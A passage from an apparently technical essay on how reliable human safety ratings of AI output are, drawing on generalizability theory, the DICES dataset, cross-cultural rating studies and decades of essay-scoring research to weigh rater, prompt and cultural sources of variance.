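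A Rasch analysis estimates how severe Rater 10 is and adjusts that rater's scores. Generalizability theory treats Rater 10 as one draw from a pool and estimates how much the results would change with another draw. A developer who already has ratings from unequal panels needs a Rasch analysis, and one deciding how many raters to hire needs generalizability theory. In the invented example with separate panels, a perfect correction for severity would bring the generalizability coefficient back from 0.51 to 0.69. It could go no higher, because the correction does not account for raters who favour particular models or for cultures that rank models differently.

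Correcting for a rater's severity is harder to justify when the ratings concern values. An essay marker who always scores a point below everyone else is probably misapplying a shared guide, but a safety rater who flags more answers than everyone else may sincerely think that more of them are unsafe. The correction replaces that opinion with the verdict of a rater of average strictness. It also measures severity only relative to the other raters, so it cannot detect that a whole panel is too strict or too lenient.

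### A hundred raters on the same conversations

Every rater in the US part of the DICES study judged all 350 conversations, so the study can show how much individuals differ over safety. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They chose the conversations so that earlier raters had labelled about half of them unsafe. Because a single chatbot produced all the replies, the data can show which raters are strict but not which models they prefer.

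Of the 36,400 ratings that remained after quality checks, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. A chatbot could therefore pass with one group and fail with the other on the same replies.

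*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

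Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with the ones from India and the US, which gave 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They fitted multilevel models (another name for mixed models) with shifts for raters and conversations. Their estimates imply that differences in severity make up a little under 30% of the variation in single ratings, and differences between conversations a little over 30%. The remaining 40% or so includes personal taste, carelessness and chance. (These shares refer to an underlying scale of perceived harm, not to the three labels.)

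A conversation's severity rating depends almost as much on who rates it as on the conversation itself. With the usual panel of five, the average rating would typically be off by about two-fifths of the standard deviation between conversations, which is enough to change the verdict on many borderline cases. With 104 raters, the error falls to less than a tenth of that standard deviation.

Homan and colleagues found that race alone made no clear difference once they held other traits constant, but combinations of traits did. South Asian women flagged more conversations than White raters, and East Asian women flagged fewer. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity of harm. Their estimated chance of flagging a conversation rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when experts considered it extreme, an increase of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for White raters.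 Only ten raters were Indigenous, so a few individuals could have had a large influence on that result.

Demographic traits explain little of the spread between raters. Saakyan and colleagues found that accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity in a model reduced the spread by 7.4% in the DICES ratings from India and the US, and by about 5% on average across eight datasets. Accounting for cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to a values survey, reduced it by a similar amount.

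Homan and colleagues attribute a bigger role to demographics. In one of their models, demographic traits and the phase of data collection together explain 28% of the variation. But phase made the largest difference, and the conversations in the third phase were more harmful by design, so much of the 28% probably reflects differences between the conversations rather than between the raters.

### Values and past ratings as predictors

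If demographics predict little about a rater's judgments, researchers can ask about moral values directly. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate human-written social media comments and fill in a questionnaire about moral concerns. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region.

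Some of those individual differences were related to moral concerns. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care (concern about emotional and physical harm) rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on a five-point scale. For Purity (concern about bodily and spiritual degradation), the difference was 0.05 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small compared with the spread of the ratings, which had a standard deviation of more than one point in every region Davani and colleagues report.

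*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports more discouraging results for questionnaires. The researchers asked 100 people in the US to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100, and measured the raters' values, moral concerns and empathy. These measures and demographics explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests. Even allowing for that, demographics and questionnaire scores are far from enough to predict how someone will rate.

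People's past ratings predict their other ratings better than their demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict people's ratings and varied the information it received about each person. It received no information, the person's demographics, their earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another language model had inferred from those ratings. They tested the model on people who were not in the training data.

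Raters' own earlier ratings gave the best predictions on the four datasets large enough for firm conclusions, including DICES. Value profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics added little except in a US opinion survey, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise found that training on individuals' own ratings improved predictions by a relatively large margin, while training on gender, age, race and education did not help significantly.

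The results are much better evidence that raters differ in stable ways than evidence of why they differ, and they do not establish that values drive the ratings. Earlier ratings also reflect how strict a person is, so a profile that describes someone as cautious about harm may only restate that they flag a lot. On DICES, sorting raters into two groups by profile preserved 60% of the useful information, roughly what one would expect if the main division were between strict and lenient people.

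Demographic groups can still differ on average. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than members of any other racial group did. But even a clear difference between group averages can be a poor guide to how a particular person will rate. In the lynching example, the gap between Black and White raters was 34 points, yet anyone who guessed that every Black rater would call the conversation unsafe and no White rater would do so would have been wrong about a third of the time.

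### Inattention, and filters against it

Some of this disagreement surely comes from inattention, and a sceptic could argue that much of it does. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, expect some noise from tiredness, mistakes and unclear instructions in any rating task, including those where people can reasonably disagree. They recommend practice rounds, clear instructions and short sessions.

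More detailed instructions are not always better, though. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers classifying television violence who were so focused on agreement between raters that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted this classification, even though the raters agreed on it.

Inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody can predict random clicks from a person's earlier clicks, so Sorensen and colleagues' successful predictions must reflect something more stable. Random clicking would also produce a 34-point gap between Black and White raters only by chance. But successful prediction does not rule out every kind of inattention, because someone who labels everything "safe" without reading is very easy to predict and looks like an extremely lenient rater.

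Researchers therefore screen raters. Davani and colleagues included five control comments among the 40 that each person rated, and removed people who failed the check. Such a check catches people who aren't reading, provided that no attentive person could sincerely give the "wrong" answer. If the control is a comment that most people find offensive, the check also tests whether raters agree with the majority.

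Aroyo and colleagues screened the DICES raters for haste, identical answers and unusually frequent disagreement with others, then inspected the suspicious cases by hand before removing anyone. Among the 123 US raters, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may simply have been more careless, and the racial groups are too small to support much of a conclusion. Still, the removals left a carefully balanced pool less balanced, and the team acknowledges that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

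Disagreement with others is the riskiest of these criteria. Suppose 90 of 100 raters respond to conversations like the lynching example as the White raters did, and ten respond as the Black raters did. About 39% of the pool would call such a conversation unsafe, so the majority verdict would be "safe". Members of the smaller group would disagree with that verdict 70% of the time, and everyone else 36% of the time. A filter for frequent disagreement would single out the smaller group even if all ten had read every conversation in full. Removing them would raise the agreement statistics and make the data look better.

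Response times and identical answers are safer signals of inattention because they don't depend on what other people think. Asking raters to judge a few items twice would also help distinguish real objections from lapses of attention. Raters could also be allowed to explain their scores, since an odd score is hard to dismiss as carelessness when the rater gives a reason for it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, some raters used a comment box to give moral reasons and to raise concerns that the instructions did not mention. But a third of the raters left no comments, which does not show that they weren't paying attention.

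## What essay scoring shows about raters and questions

A model's score depends on both the prompts it was given and the people who rated its answers. Few studies of AI output separate these effects, but researchers have separated them in essay scoring since the 1960s. In both settings, people read open-ended text and score it partly on their own judgment. The writer corresponds to the AI model, and the writing task to the prompt. A teacher judging how well a pupil writes usually sees the pupil's work on only a few topics.

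### A second rater or a second task

The human scores in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* come from a small but complete design. Thirty students of Mandarin at US colleges did four writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which can earn American students college credit. Two of the tasks were stories based on a series of pictures, and two were replies to emails. Two trained raters scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6, which gave these variance components:

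| Source | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Some students write better than others | 0.286 | 0.504 |
| Students do better on different tasks | 0.093 | 0.297 |
| Raters favour particular students | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 |
| Tasks differ in difficulty | 0.090 | 0.103 |
| Raters differ in severity | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Raters are harsher on particular tasks | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The two raters' scores for the same email correlated at about 0.85, but a single score had a reliability of only 0.53 as a measure of how well the student writes emails in general. For stories, the figures were 0.75 and 0.57. A student who happens to get a topic that suits them will impress both raters, so the raters can agree on a score that overstates the student's general skill.

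Longer coursework shows the same pattern. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, a study of the US graduate admissions test, used two pieces of course writing from each of 217 students. Two readers' scores for the same piece correlated at 0.70, but the average of a student's two pieces had a reliability of 0.54, which implies that scores on the two pieces correlated at only about 0.37. The researchers call their estimate conservative because the two assignments were not designed to be equivalent.

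The AP Chinese components show what a second rater or a second task would add when the aim is to rank students:

| | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| One task, two raters | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Two tasks, the same rater for both | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two tasks, a different rater for each | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Two tasks, two raters for both | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The second, third and fourth rows all use two ratings per student. A second rater on the same text halves the error from raters but leaves the error from the choice of task unchanged. A second text with a new rater halves both, so in this model it is never worse. If one person has to mark both texts, a second text is still better than a second rater as long as the students' unevenness across tasks (0.297 for emails) is larger than the raters' favouritism (0.054). With only one email per student, no number of raters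 could raise the reliability above 0.63.

Averaging over both kinds of task gives a higher coefficient, 0.81 with two stories, two emails and two raters. With a single rater, each student would need to write four stories and four emails to reach 0.80. All of these figures are rough because they come from only 30 students, two raters and two tasks of each kind.

In *Dependability of New ESL Writing Test Scores*, Lee and Kantor reached a similar conclusion about a much bigger exam, the TOEFL, which tests the English of non-native speakers. After analysing trial tasks, they concluded that adding tasks would raise reliability more efficiently than adding ratings per essay. Among designs with one rating per essay, those that sent an examinee's different tasks to different raters did relatively well, as expected from the table above. According to ETS's *Using Generalizability Theory in Test Design*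 (2004), the same held for speaking tasks, where raters agreed closely but some tasks were hard for some examinees and not for others.

### Twelve texts from each pupil

Two tasks of each type are too few to show whether a writer's performance varies by topic or by type of writing. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, had 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12 write 12 texts each, three in each of four genres: persuasive letters, argumentative essays, adventure stories and personal stories. Most texts went to three student teachers from a pool of 32, who compared each text with an average one worth 100 points. A text that seemed twice as good got 200.

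Only 10% of the variance in scores came from some pupils being better writers than others. Another 19% arose because different pupils did better on different tasks within the same genre, and 4% because different pupils did better in different genres. Differences in severity between the raters of a task accounted for 18%. The largest share, 36%, was a residual that combines raters' reactions to particular pupils' texts with error.

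Suppose a school can afford 24 ratings per pupil and wants to rank its pupils. By these components, the reliability would be:

- 0.29 if 24 raters all read one text
- 0.71 if two raters read each of 12 texts, three from each genre
- 0.75 if one rater reads each of 24 texts, six from each genre

A pass mark needs more texts and ratings, because genres differ in difficulty and raters in severity. No school is likely to reach a dependability coefficient of 0.70, which Bouwer and colleagues estimate would take 24 texts in six genres, with three raters for each text.

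Ranking pupils on a single genre is easier to support than ranking them on writing in general, though not always by much. For personal stories, a reliability of 0.70 would take three stories with three raters each, while each of the other genres would take five texts and five raters. Bouwer and colleagues suggest that the pupils wrote about themselves more consistently because they had more practice at it.

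Their data come from one age group in three schools, but the unevenness across tasks is typical. They cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Huang that attributed about a quarter of the variance in performance scores to different people doing better on different tasks, and roughly 10% to differences in task difficulty.

### When the task decides how well people agree

The task also affects whether raters agree. In *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, Bayerl and Paul (2007) applied generalizability theory to a 1991 study in which four teams transcribed speech sounds. Differences between the teams explained 0.4% of the variance in percentage agreement, while the level of detail required explained 34% and the consonant being transcribed explained 26%. Average agreement was 89% for broad transcription and 64% for detailed transcription.

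Bayerl and Paul conclude that the project had chosen and trained its teams well, and that simplifying the task would improve reliability more than retraining people. That seems right for this project, but the result is limited, because teams can have equal rates of agreement and still give different labels. If four national teams each reached 80% agreement among their own members on which jokes are offensive, the team component would be zero even if the teams disagreed about every joke.

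### What training and rubrics achieve

In the classic study *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers to sort 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they received no training or common standard. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% got at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

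More than half of the variability was error or individual taste. The rest included substantial agreement about which papers were good, plus five "schools of thought", groups of readers who graded in similar ways. These groups did not simply match the readers' professions. Readers in the same field agreed poorly with one another, and slightly better with the English teachers.

Exam boards respond to this with rubrics, practice scoring and regular checks. How much these help seems to depend on what people are judging. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2024) examines mathematics teaching in about 300 US primary school classrooms. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. They watched videos of lessons and scored 13 aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher explained ideas or dealt with pupils'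 mistakes. Yet the rank correlation between raters ranged from only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect, and was 0.27 for teachers' explanations.

These experts agreed about as well as Diederich's untrained readers, though the comparison is a little unfair to them because the four aspects Hardy examines most closely have only three possible scores, and the labels were very unevenly distributed, which tends to lower correlations. Still, US schools use such ratings to evaluate teachers. Hardy argues that simple agreement figures can hide faults in the criteria, since a rubric can be worded so that two equally expert people reach different scores.

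In the Dutch study, experience made little difference to how reliably raters ranked pupils. Teachers with at least five years in the upper primary grades scored the same persuasive letters as the student teachers. The experienced teachers differed less in severity, which accounted for 18% of the variance in their scores, compared with 24% for the student teachers. But for ranking pupils, a single letter scored by a single rater had a reliability of about 0.21 with the experienced teachers and 0.20 with the student teachers. The pupils' performance was just as uneven when experienced teachers did the scoring.

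Example texts may help more than experience does. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* tested them on writing by upper primary pupils and found that scoring against a benchmark text was associated with less variation between raters and less task-specific variation. The scores also tended to match those from other methods, which is some evidence that the raters had not merely learned to copy the benchmark.

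### Scorers from 53 countries

International school tests provide the best evidence on whether people from different countries can apply one standard. In the Progress in International Reading Literacy Study (PIRLS), pupils read passages and answer questions in their own words. Staff in each country score the answers using detailed guides with examples of acceptable responses for each score, and the organisers train them extensively.

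In *Reviewing the PIRLS 2021 Achievement Item Statistics*, Bristol, Mullis and colleagues (2023) report a cross-country check in which scorers from 53 countries and one additional region independently scored the same 200 pupil answers to each of 18 questions. The answers were in English, so only countries with scorers proficient in English could take part. Each answer had up to 1,431 pairs of scores, and on average 92.5% of the pairs matched exactly.

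Two scorers from the same country agreed 95% of the time on average, so they disagreed about 5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for scorers from different countries. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the national checks covered more questions and used each country's own test languages. National averages also varied considerably. PIRLS (2023) reports 88% agreement in Malta, North Macedonia and Saudi Arabia, so scorers within those countries disagreed more than scorers from different countries usually did on the English answers.

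Scorers' agreement depended more on the question than on their country. In its item-by-item results, PIRLS (2023) lists cross-country agreement of 99.7% and 76.8% for two questions about the same passage on the history of flight. The scorers, their training and the language were the same for both questions.

The effect of training on agreement is harder to measure, because nobody scored the answers without training. Average agreement across countries rose from 85% in the 2011 round of PIRLS to 92.5% in 2021, but the two rounds used different questions, so the rise may not reflect better training. Ten of the 2021 questions also appear in the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *PIRLS 2016 Cross-Country Scoring Reliability for the Constructed Response Items*. Average agreement on those ten was 90.4% in 2016 and 91.2% in 2021. Agreement on each question changed by no more than about three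 points, so the questions that were hard to score consistently in 2016 were still hard in 2021.

Some of this exact agreement may be due to chance, but PIRLS is still good evidence that people from different countries can score text consistently when they have a detailed guide and the question has an acceptable answer. PIRLS was not designed to test whether they would have written the same guide.

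### When raters have no shared standard

Essay raters learn to apply a standard set by someone else. The AP Chinese guidelines, for instance, required a story to cover all four pictures to earn the top score, which any careful reader can check. Raters asked whether a chatbot's reply is "unsafe overall for any reason" have no such criteria to apply.

A developer can write a scoring guide. If its policy forbids instructions for making weapons, it can train raters in any country to recognise them, and most disagreement will then be the kind of error that exam boards try to remove. PIRLS results suggest that this could work well for clear rules. But the score would measure how well the model follows the developer's policy, and high agreement would not show that the raters approve of that policy. Benchmark answers raise the same problem. If raters in Thailand and Brazil compare jokes about a king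 with an "average" joke, whoever picks the average joke has already decided much of what the two groups might disagree about.

For open questions about values, Diederich's readers are probably a better model than trained examiners. Like people judging values, they had some common ground, differed widely in individual taste, and fell into a few broad camps that their professions did not explain. Few people would object to training readers to agree on spelling. Training could also have brought the camps together on what makes writing good, but only by telling most of them that their view was wrong.

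The essay studies therefore can't show that raters matter little in AI evaluation. Rater severity accounted for about 13% of the variance in the AP Chinese scores for stories and 8% for emails, compared with a little under 30% in the DICES safety ratings. The comparison is loose because the two analyses use different scales, but one would expect a higher share when raters bring their own standards.

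### What carries over to prompts

The finding about tasks carries over better to judging AI, because it does not depend on a shared rubric. Pupils write better on some topics than on others, regardless of who marks their essays, and AI models also do better on some tasks than on others. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction between models and benchmarks was by far the largest source of variance. A verdict based on a few prompts may therefore not hold for other prompts, even if every rater agrees with it.

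The invented evaluation from earlier shows how much this can matter. With 100 prompts and five raters, its generalizability coefficient was 0.69. With only four prompts, it would be 0.41. Raising the number of raters from five to 50 would then bring it to 0.51, while raising the number of prompts from four to 40 would bring it to 0.67. Adding more prompts after that would help little, and even unlimited prompts would only bring the coefficient to 0.71, because the same five raters from one country would still be judging on a single day. So as an evaluation grows, the choice of raters comes to matter more than the choice of prompts.

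It is also quicker to collect responses to many prompts from AI models than from pupils. A child may need most of a lesson to write an essay, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds, so rating takes up most of the time. The TOEFL results suggest having raters cover many prompts, with one rating per response, provided that the same rater scores every model's answer to a given prompt.

This advice works for comparing models, but it would hide the kind of disagreement that matters for values. If only one person had rated the conversation about the lynching tree, nobody could have seen how much Black and White raters disagreed about it. An evaluator who wants to know who objects to a response needs many people to rate it.

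Adding more prompts of one type also has limits. Bouwer and colleagues warn that scores from a single genre do not support claims about writing in general. Likewise, scores from a hundred prompts that all ask for medical advice do not support claims about a model's alignment in general. In their data, the shift in scores from genre to genre was small, at 4% of the variance, but the benchmark results suggest it may be much larger for AI models.

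Whether such unevenness is error is also debatable. Bouwer and colleagues note that some researchers regard it as part of writing ability, because they think nobody has a single level of skill that holds in every context. A model might be similarly uneven, answering medical questions carefully and political ones recklessly. Averaging over more prompts would give it a more precise overall score, but a user who only asks about politics would learn more from a separate score for political questions.

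## How ratings differ between cultures

Culture can affect ratings through the components c, mc and ic, and each of them threatens a different verdict.

Suppose a model needs an average rating of 3.5 to pass, and raters in the US give model A 4.0 and model B 3.6. If raters in India score every model 0.4 points lower (c), A still ranks above B, but B fails. If they instead give A 3.6 and B 4.0 (mc), the ranking reverses, although neither country's raters are harsher overall.

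Raters in the two countries might also agree on both averages but object to different responses. Such disagreements largely cancel out in a model's average, but they matter when someone acts on a single response, for instance by filtering it out.

### Eight datasets

The broadest evidence comes from the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed. Four concern AI output: the India and US ratings in DICES, the conversations in PRISM, and two sets of AI-generated images, DIVE and CulturalFrames. The other four, which mostly concern human-written text, are D3CODE (the social media comments from Davani and colleagues' study), CREHate and NLPositionality (both on hate speech), and Severity (a survey about types of harmful content online).

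| | Raters | Where raters come from | Raters per item | Do countries share items? | Cut in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 119 | US and India | 52 | Yes, balanced by country | 7.6% |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 countries | 30 | Yes, balanced by country | 5.2% |
| CREHate | 1,039 | 5 countries | 26 | Yes, balanced by country | 0.4% |
| Severity | 1,416 | 8 countries | 742 | Yes, balanced by country | 3.3% |
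| DIVE | 636 | Living in the UK or US, born in 50 countries | 32 | Yes, but not balanced | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 16 countries | 18 | Yes, but not balanced | 1.7% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 10 countries | 3 | No | 18.4% |
| PRISM | 1,303 | Born in 69 countries | 1 | No | 1.4% |

In the first four datasets, people from every country rated the same items, though each rater usually saw only some of them. DIVE and NLPositionality also have many raters per item, but their raters are not balanced by cultural background, and 97% of NLPositionality's raters came from a single cultural zone.

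In CulturalFrames, each culture's raters judged their own set of images. If raters from one country complain more about stereotypes, they may be stricter, or the image generators may have portrayed their country worse. PRISM has a similar problem because its participants rated only their own conversations.

### How the analysis works

Twenty-one countries are too many for some of these datasets, so Saakyan and colleagues grouped the countries into cultural zones. They took the zones from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's values.

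The map's first axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in political decisions. Together the axes explain over 70% of the variation in survey answers between countries. Countries with similar values and histories form zones such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and the African-Islamic zone. Geography matters less. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin America zone.

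For ratings on a numerical scale, the analysis starts from a mixed model without culture:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is how harmful rater i considers item j, $\beta_0$ is the overall level, $u_i$ is the rater's severity, $v_j$ is the item's tendency to attract harsh ratings, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. A second model adds a shift for the rater's cultural zone:

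$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{zone(i)} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Some differences between raters now count as differences between zones, so the variance of $u_i$ shrinks by the amount shown in the last column of the table. Further models add age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, and then let their effects vary by zone. For yes-or-no ratings, Saakyan and colleagues used the log-odds version of the same models.

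The average cut is 5.1%, but it would be 3.2% without CulturalFrames. The improvement in fit was statistically significant in every dataset except CREHate and NLPositionality.

Zones also improved the fit in six of the eight datasets after the models accounted for demographics. The exceptions were NLPositionality and DIVE. Everyone in DIVE lived in the UK or the US, and their ethnicity probably gave much the same information as their country of birth.

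All these models give each zone a single shift that applies to every item, so they measure c. If Indian raters are stricter about religion and more relaxed about politics, these differences can cancel out in the shift, and the disagreement ends up in the residual.

### Five per cent of what?

Raters are only one source of variation in ratings, so a 5% cut in rater variance is a smaller share of the total. In D3CODE, single ratings had a variance of 1.97. Differences between raters accounted for 0.43 of this, differences between comments and their topics for another 0.43, and the residual for 1.11. Zones explained 5.2% of the raters' 0.43, or about 0.022, which is 1% of the total. By the same calculation, zones explained about 3% of the total in DICES and 0.5% in DIVE and PRISM. Davani and colleagues put the share for country in their data at 2.9%, which is higher partly because zones merge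 countries that differ.

Such small shares can still occur alongside noticeable gaps between groups. The estimates for DICES imply that a typical American rater had a 26% chance of calling a conversation unsafe when experts considered it moderately harmful, while a typical Indian rater had a 50% chance. But raters within each country differed so much that a randomly chosen Indian rater would be stricter than a randomly chosen American rater only about two times in three. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the estimates come from just 119 raters.

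A small c can still matter for a pass mark if all the raters come from one zone. In D3CODE, the zone would contribute as much error as the raters' individual severity in a panel of about 18 people from one zone. With 100 people, it would contribute more than five times as much.

Raters from the same culture may be lenient on one task and strict on another. D3CODE raters in the Confucian zone were the most lenient, scoring comments 0.19 points less offensive on average than raters in English-speaking countries. In PRISM, people born in the Confucian zone gave AI answers the lowest safety scores, about 7 points out of 100 below people born in English-speaking countries. PRISM had few participants from that zone, and they chose their own subjects, so the contrast is weak evidence. Still, the two results don't support using one correction per culture for every task.

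### One item in ten

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that people from different cultures judge differently. They divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants, such as traditional countries with survival values and secular countries with self-expression values. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe.

To apply this definition, they estimated the probability $H_{iq}$ that a majority of quadrant q would consider item i unsafe. They then multiplied it by the probabilities that every other quadrant would consider the item safe:

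$$S_{iq} = H_{iq} \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{iq'})$$

An item was culturally sensitive if this score was above 0.5 for one quadrant. On most rating scales, any score other than the mildest counted as "unsafe". Each quadrant needed at least three raters per item, not all of the same gender or age group.

One comment in D3CODE expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asked how many more decades it would take to wise up. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. For these two groups alone, the score is 0.98.

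Across the six datasets in which different quadrants rated the same items, an average of only 10.5% of items were culturally sensitive. The figure was 13% in DICES, 11% in D3CODE and CREHate, and 3% in Severity. (NLPositionality had only nine usable items.) The average drops to 3.4% with a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and to 0.4% with a threshold of 0.9.

Culture explains only about 1% of the variance, yet many verdicts change because a slight difference in severity is enough to change the majority's verdict on borderline cases. Suppose that in one country, the share of people who call a response unsafe ranges evenly from 0% for the mildest response to 90% for the worst, and that in a second country every share is ten points higher. If both countries cast the same number of votes, country explains 1% of the variance in individual votes. But the majority verdict differs on 11% of responses,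 those that 40% to 50% of people call unsafe in the first country and 50% to 60% in the second.

Many of the culturally sensitive items seem to be of this kind. In D3CODE, raters from traditional countries with survival values were the harshest on average, and they alone objected to 289 of the 485 sensitive comments. In DICES, the Indian raters were stricter in general, and they were the only group that would probably call 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations unsafe.

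The other 23 DICES conversations are harder to explain by general severity, because probably only the Americans, who were more lenient overall, would call them unsafe. This suggests that the two countries also disagree about particular content. Ratings of a CREHate post that congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality also suggest disagreement of this kind. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called the post harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival countries, although raters from the second group of countries flagged more posts overall.

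Chance must also account for some of the sensitive items. If people everywhere were evenly split on an item and two quadrants had three raters each, the item would still count as culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Items with a clear majority would rarely qualify by chance, but borderline ones easily could. Shuffling the raters' quadrant labels and repeating the count would show how much of the 10% to expect by chance.

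Adding a random shift for each combination of item and zone to the mixed models would give a better estimate of ic. The four balanced datasets have enough shared items to do this. Until someone does, 10% is best read as the share of verdicts that might change with a different group of raters, for any of these reasons.

### Differences within and between countries

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three sets of surveys, including one of students and teachers in 67 countries and one with representative samples from 62. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a culture and to distinguish it from others.

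*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* found that language group explained between 7% and 17% of the variance in the personal values of 144,857 workers from 31 language groups. The researchers compared this with personality, which few would say culture determines. Language group explained 3% to 12% of the variance in personality traits, which was not significantly different from the result for values.

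First impressions of faces vary little by country. In *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021) analysed ratings of 120 faces on 13 traits by 11,481 people in 45 countries. About 29% of the variance came from some people giving higher ratings than others overall, and another 16% came from individuals' reactions to particular faces. Country and region together accounted for 3.2%. The pattern held in a second dataset with 7,007 people.

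This study comes closest to the breakdown that AI evaluations need. The faces in this study correspond to items, so the 3.2% covers both c and ic, whereas the 0.5% to 3% shares in the AI safety analysis cover only c.

Individual differences matter more than culture for predicting a person's rating, because knowing the person's country helps very little. But this does not mean an evaluation can recruit all its raters in one country, since adding raters there averages out differences between individuals but not the difference between that country and others.

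The overall averages also combine topics on which cultures agree and topics on which they disagree. Strong religious views, for example, rarely concern whether a stranger's face looks trustworthy. Fischer and Schwartz found that cultures differ most on conformity, so raters would probably disagree more over answers about disobeying parents or leaving a religion than over answers about fixing a bicycle. The comments about the Catholic Church and Uganda fit this expectation, but two examples can't establish it. A convincing test would estimate ic separately for each topic.

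For verdicts on single responses, the contested items therefore matter more than the small average differences between cultures. A filter still has to classify the comment on the Church, even though cultures agree on most other comments. But Saakyan and colleagues warn that siding with whichever group objects could lead to censorship and to models that refuse too many harmless requests.

### Answers that are too alike

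Cultural differences can also look small because raters never see answers they would disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with about 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared three answers to each. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, usually one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, and the third was balanced. For example, a chatbot could offer someone struggling with a loss comfort based on faith or a secular reminder that healing takes time. Participants saw 20 of the prompts in their own language and chose among the three answers and a fourth, the default response of the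 model Llama 3.3.

Because the answers differ in their values by design, the choices are closer to judgments of value than most preference data are.

People within each country differed widely. Most scored near the middle of both axes, but every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four quadrants. Some of this spread is noise, because each person's score on an axis rests on roughly seven choices, and someone who picked among the three prepared answers at random would often score well away from the middle. Even so, the results make it hard to speak of a single American or Indian preference.

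The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had an AI judge place the answers on the two axes. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expression quadrant, and they covered a range that included only 41% of the participants' scores. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

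Most preference studies create candidate answers by sampling several times from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

A person who wants a religious answer but has to choose among four secular ones may pick the clearest, as a secular person would. The two people's ratings then agree, and the variance component ic comes out small. So if cultures rate typical chatbot answers alike, that is only weak evidence that they want the same answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on PRISM's answers did little to steer models towards particular values, and that training on more varied answers worked much better.

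Community Alignment, a public dataset built with the more varied method, contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so the dataset is promising for estimating how much of the disagreement is cultural.

### Do cultures rank models differently?

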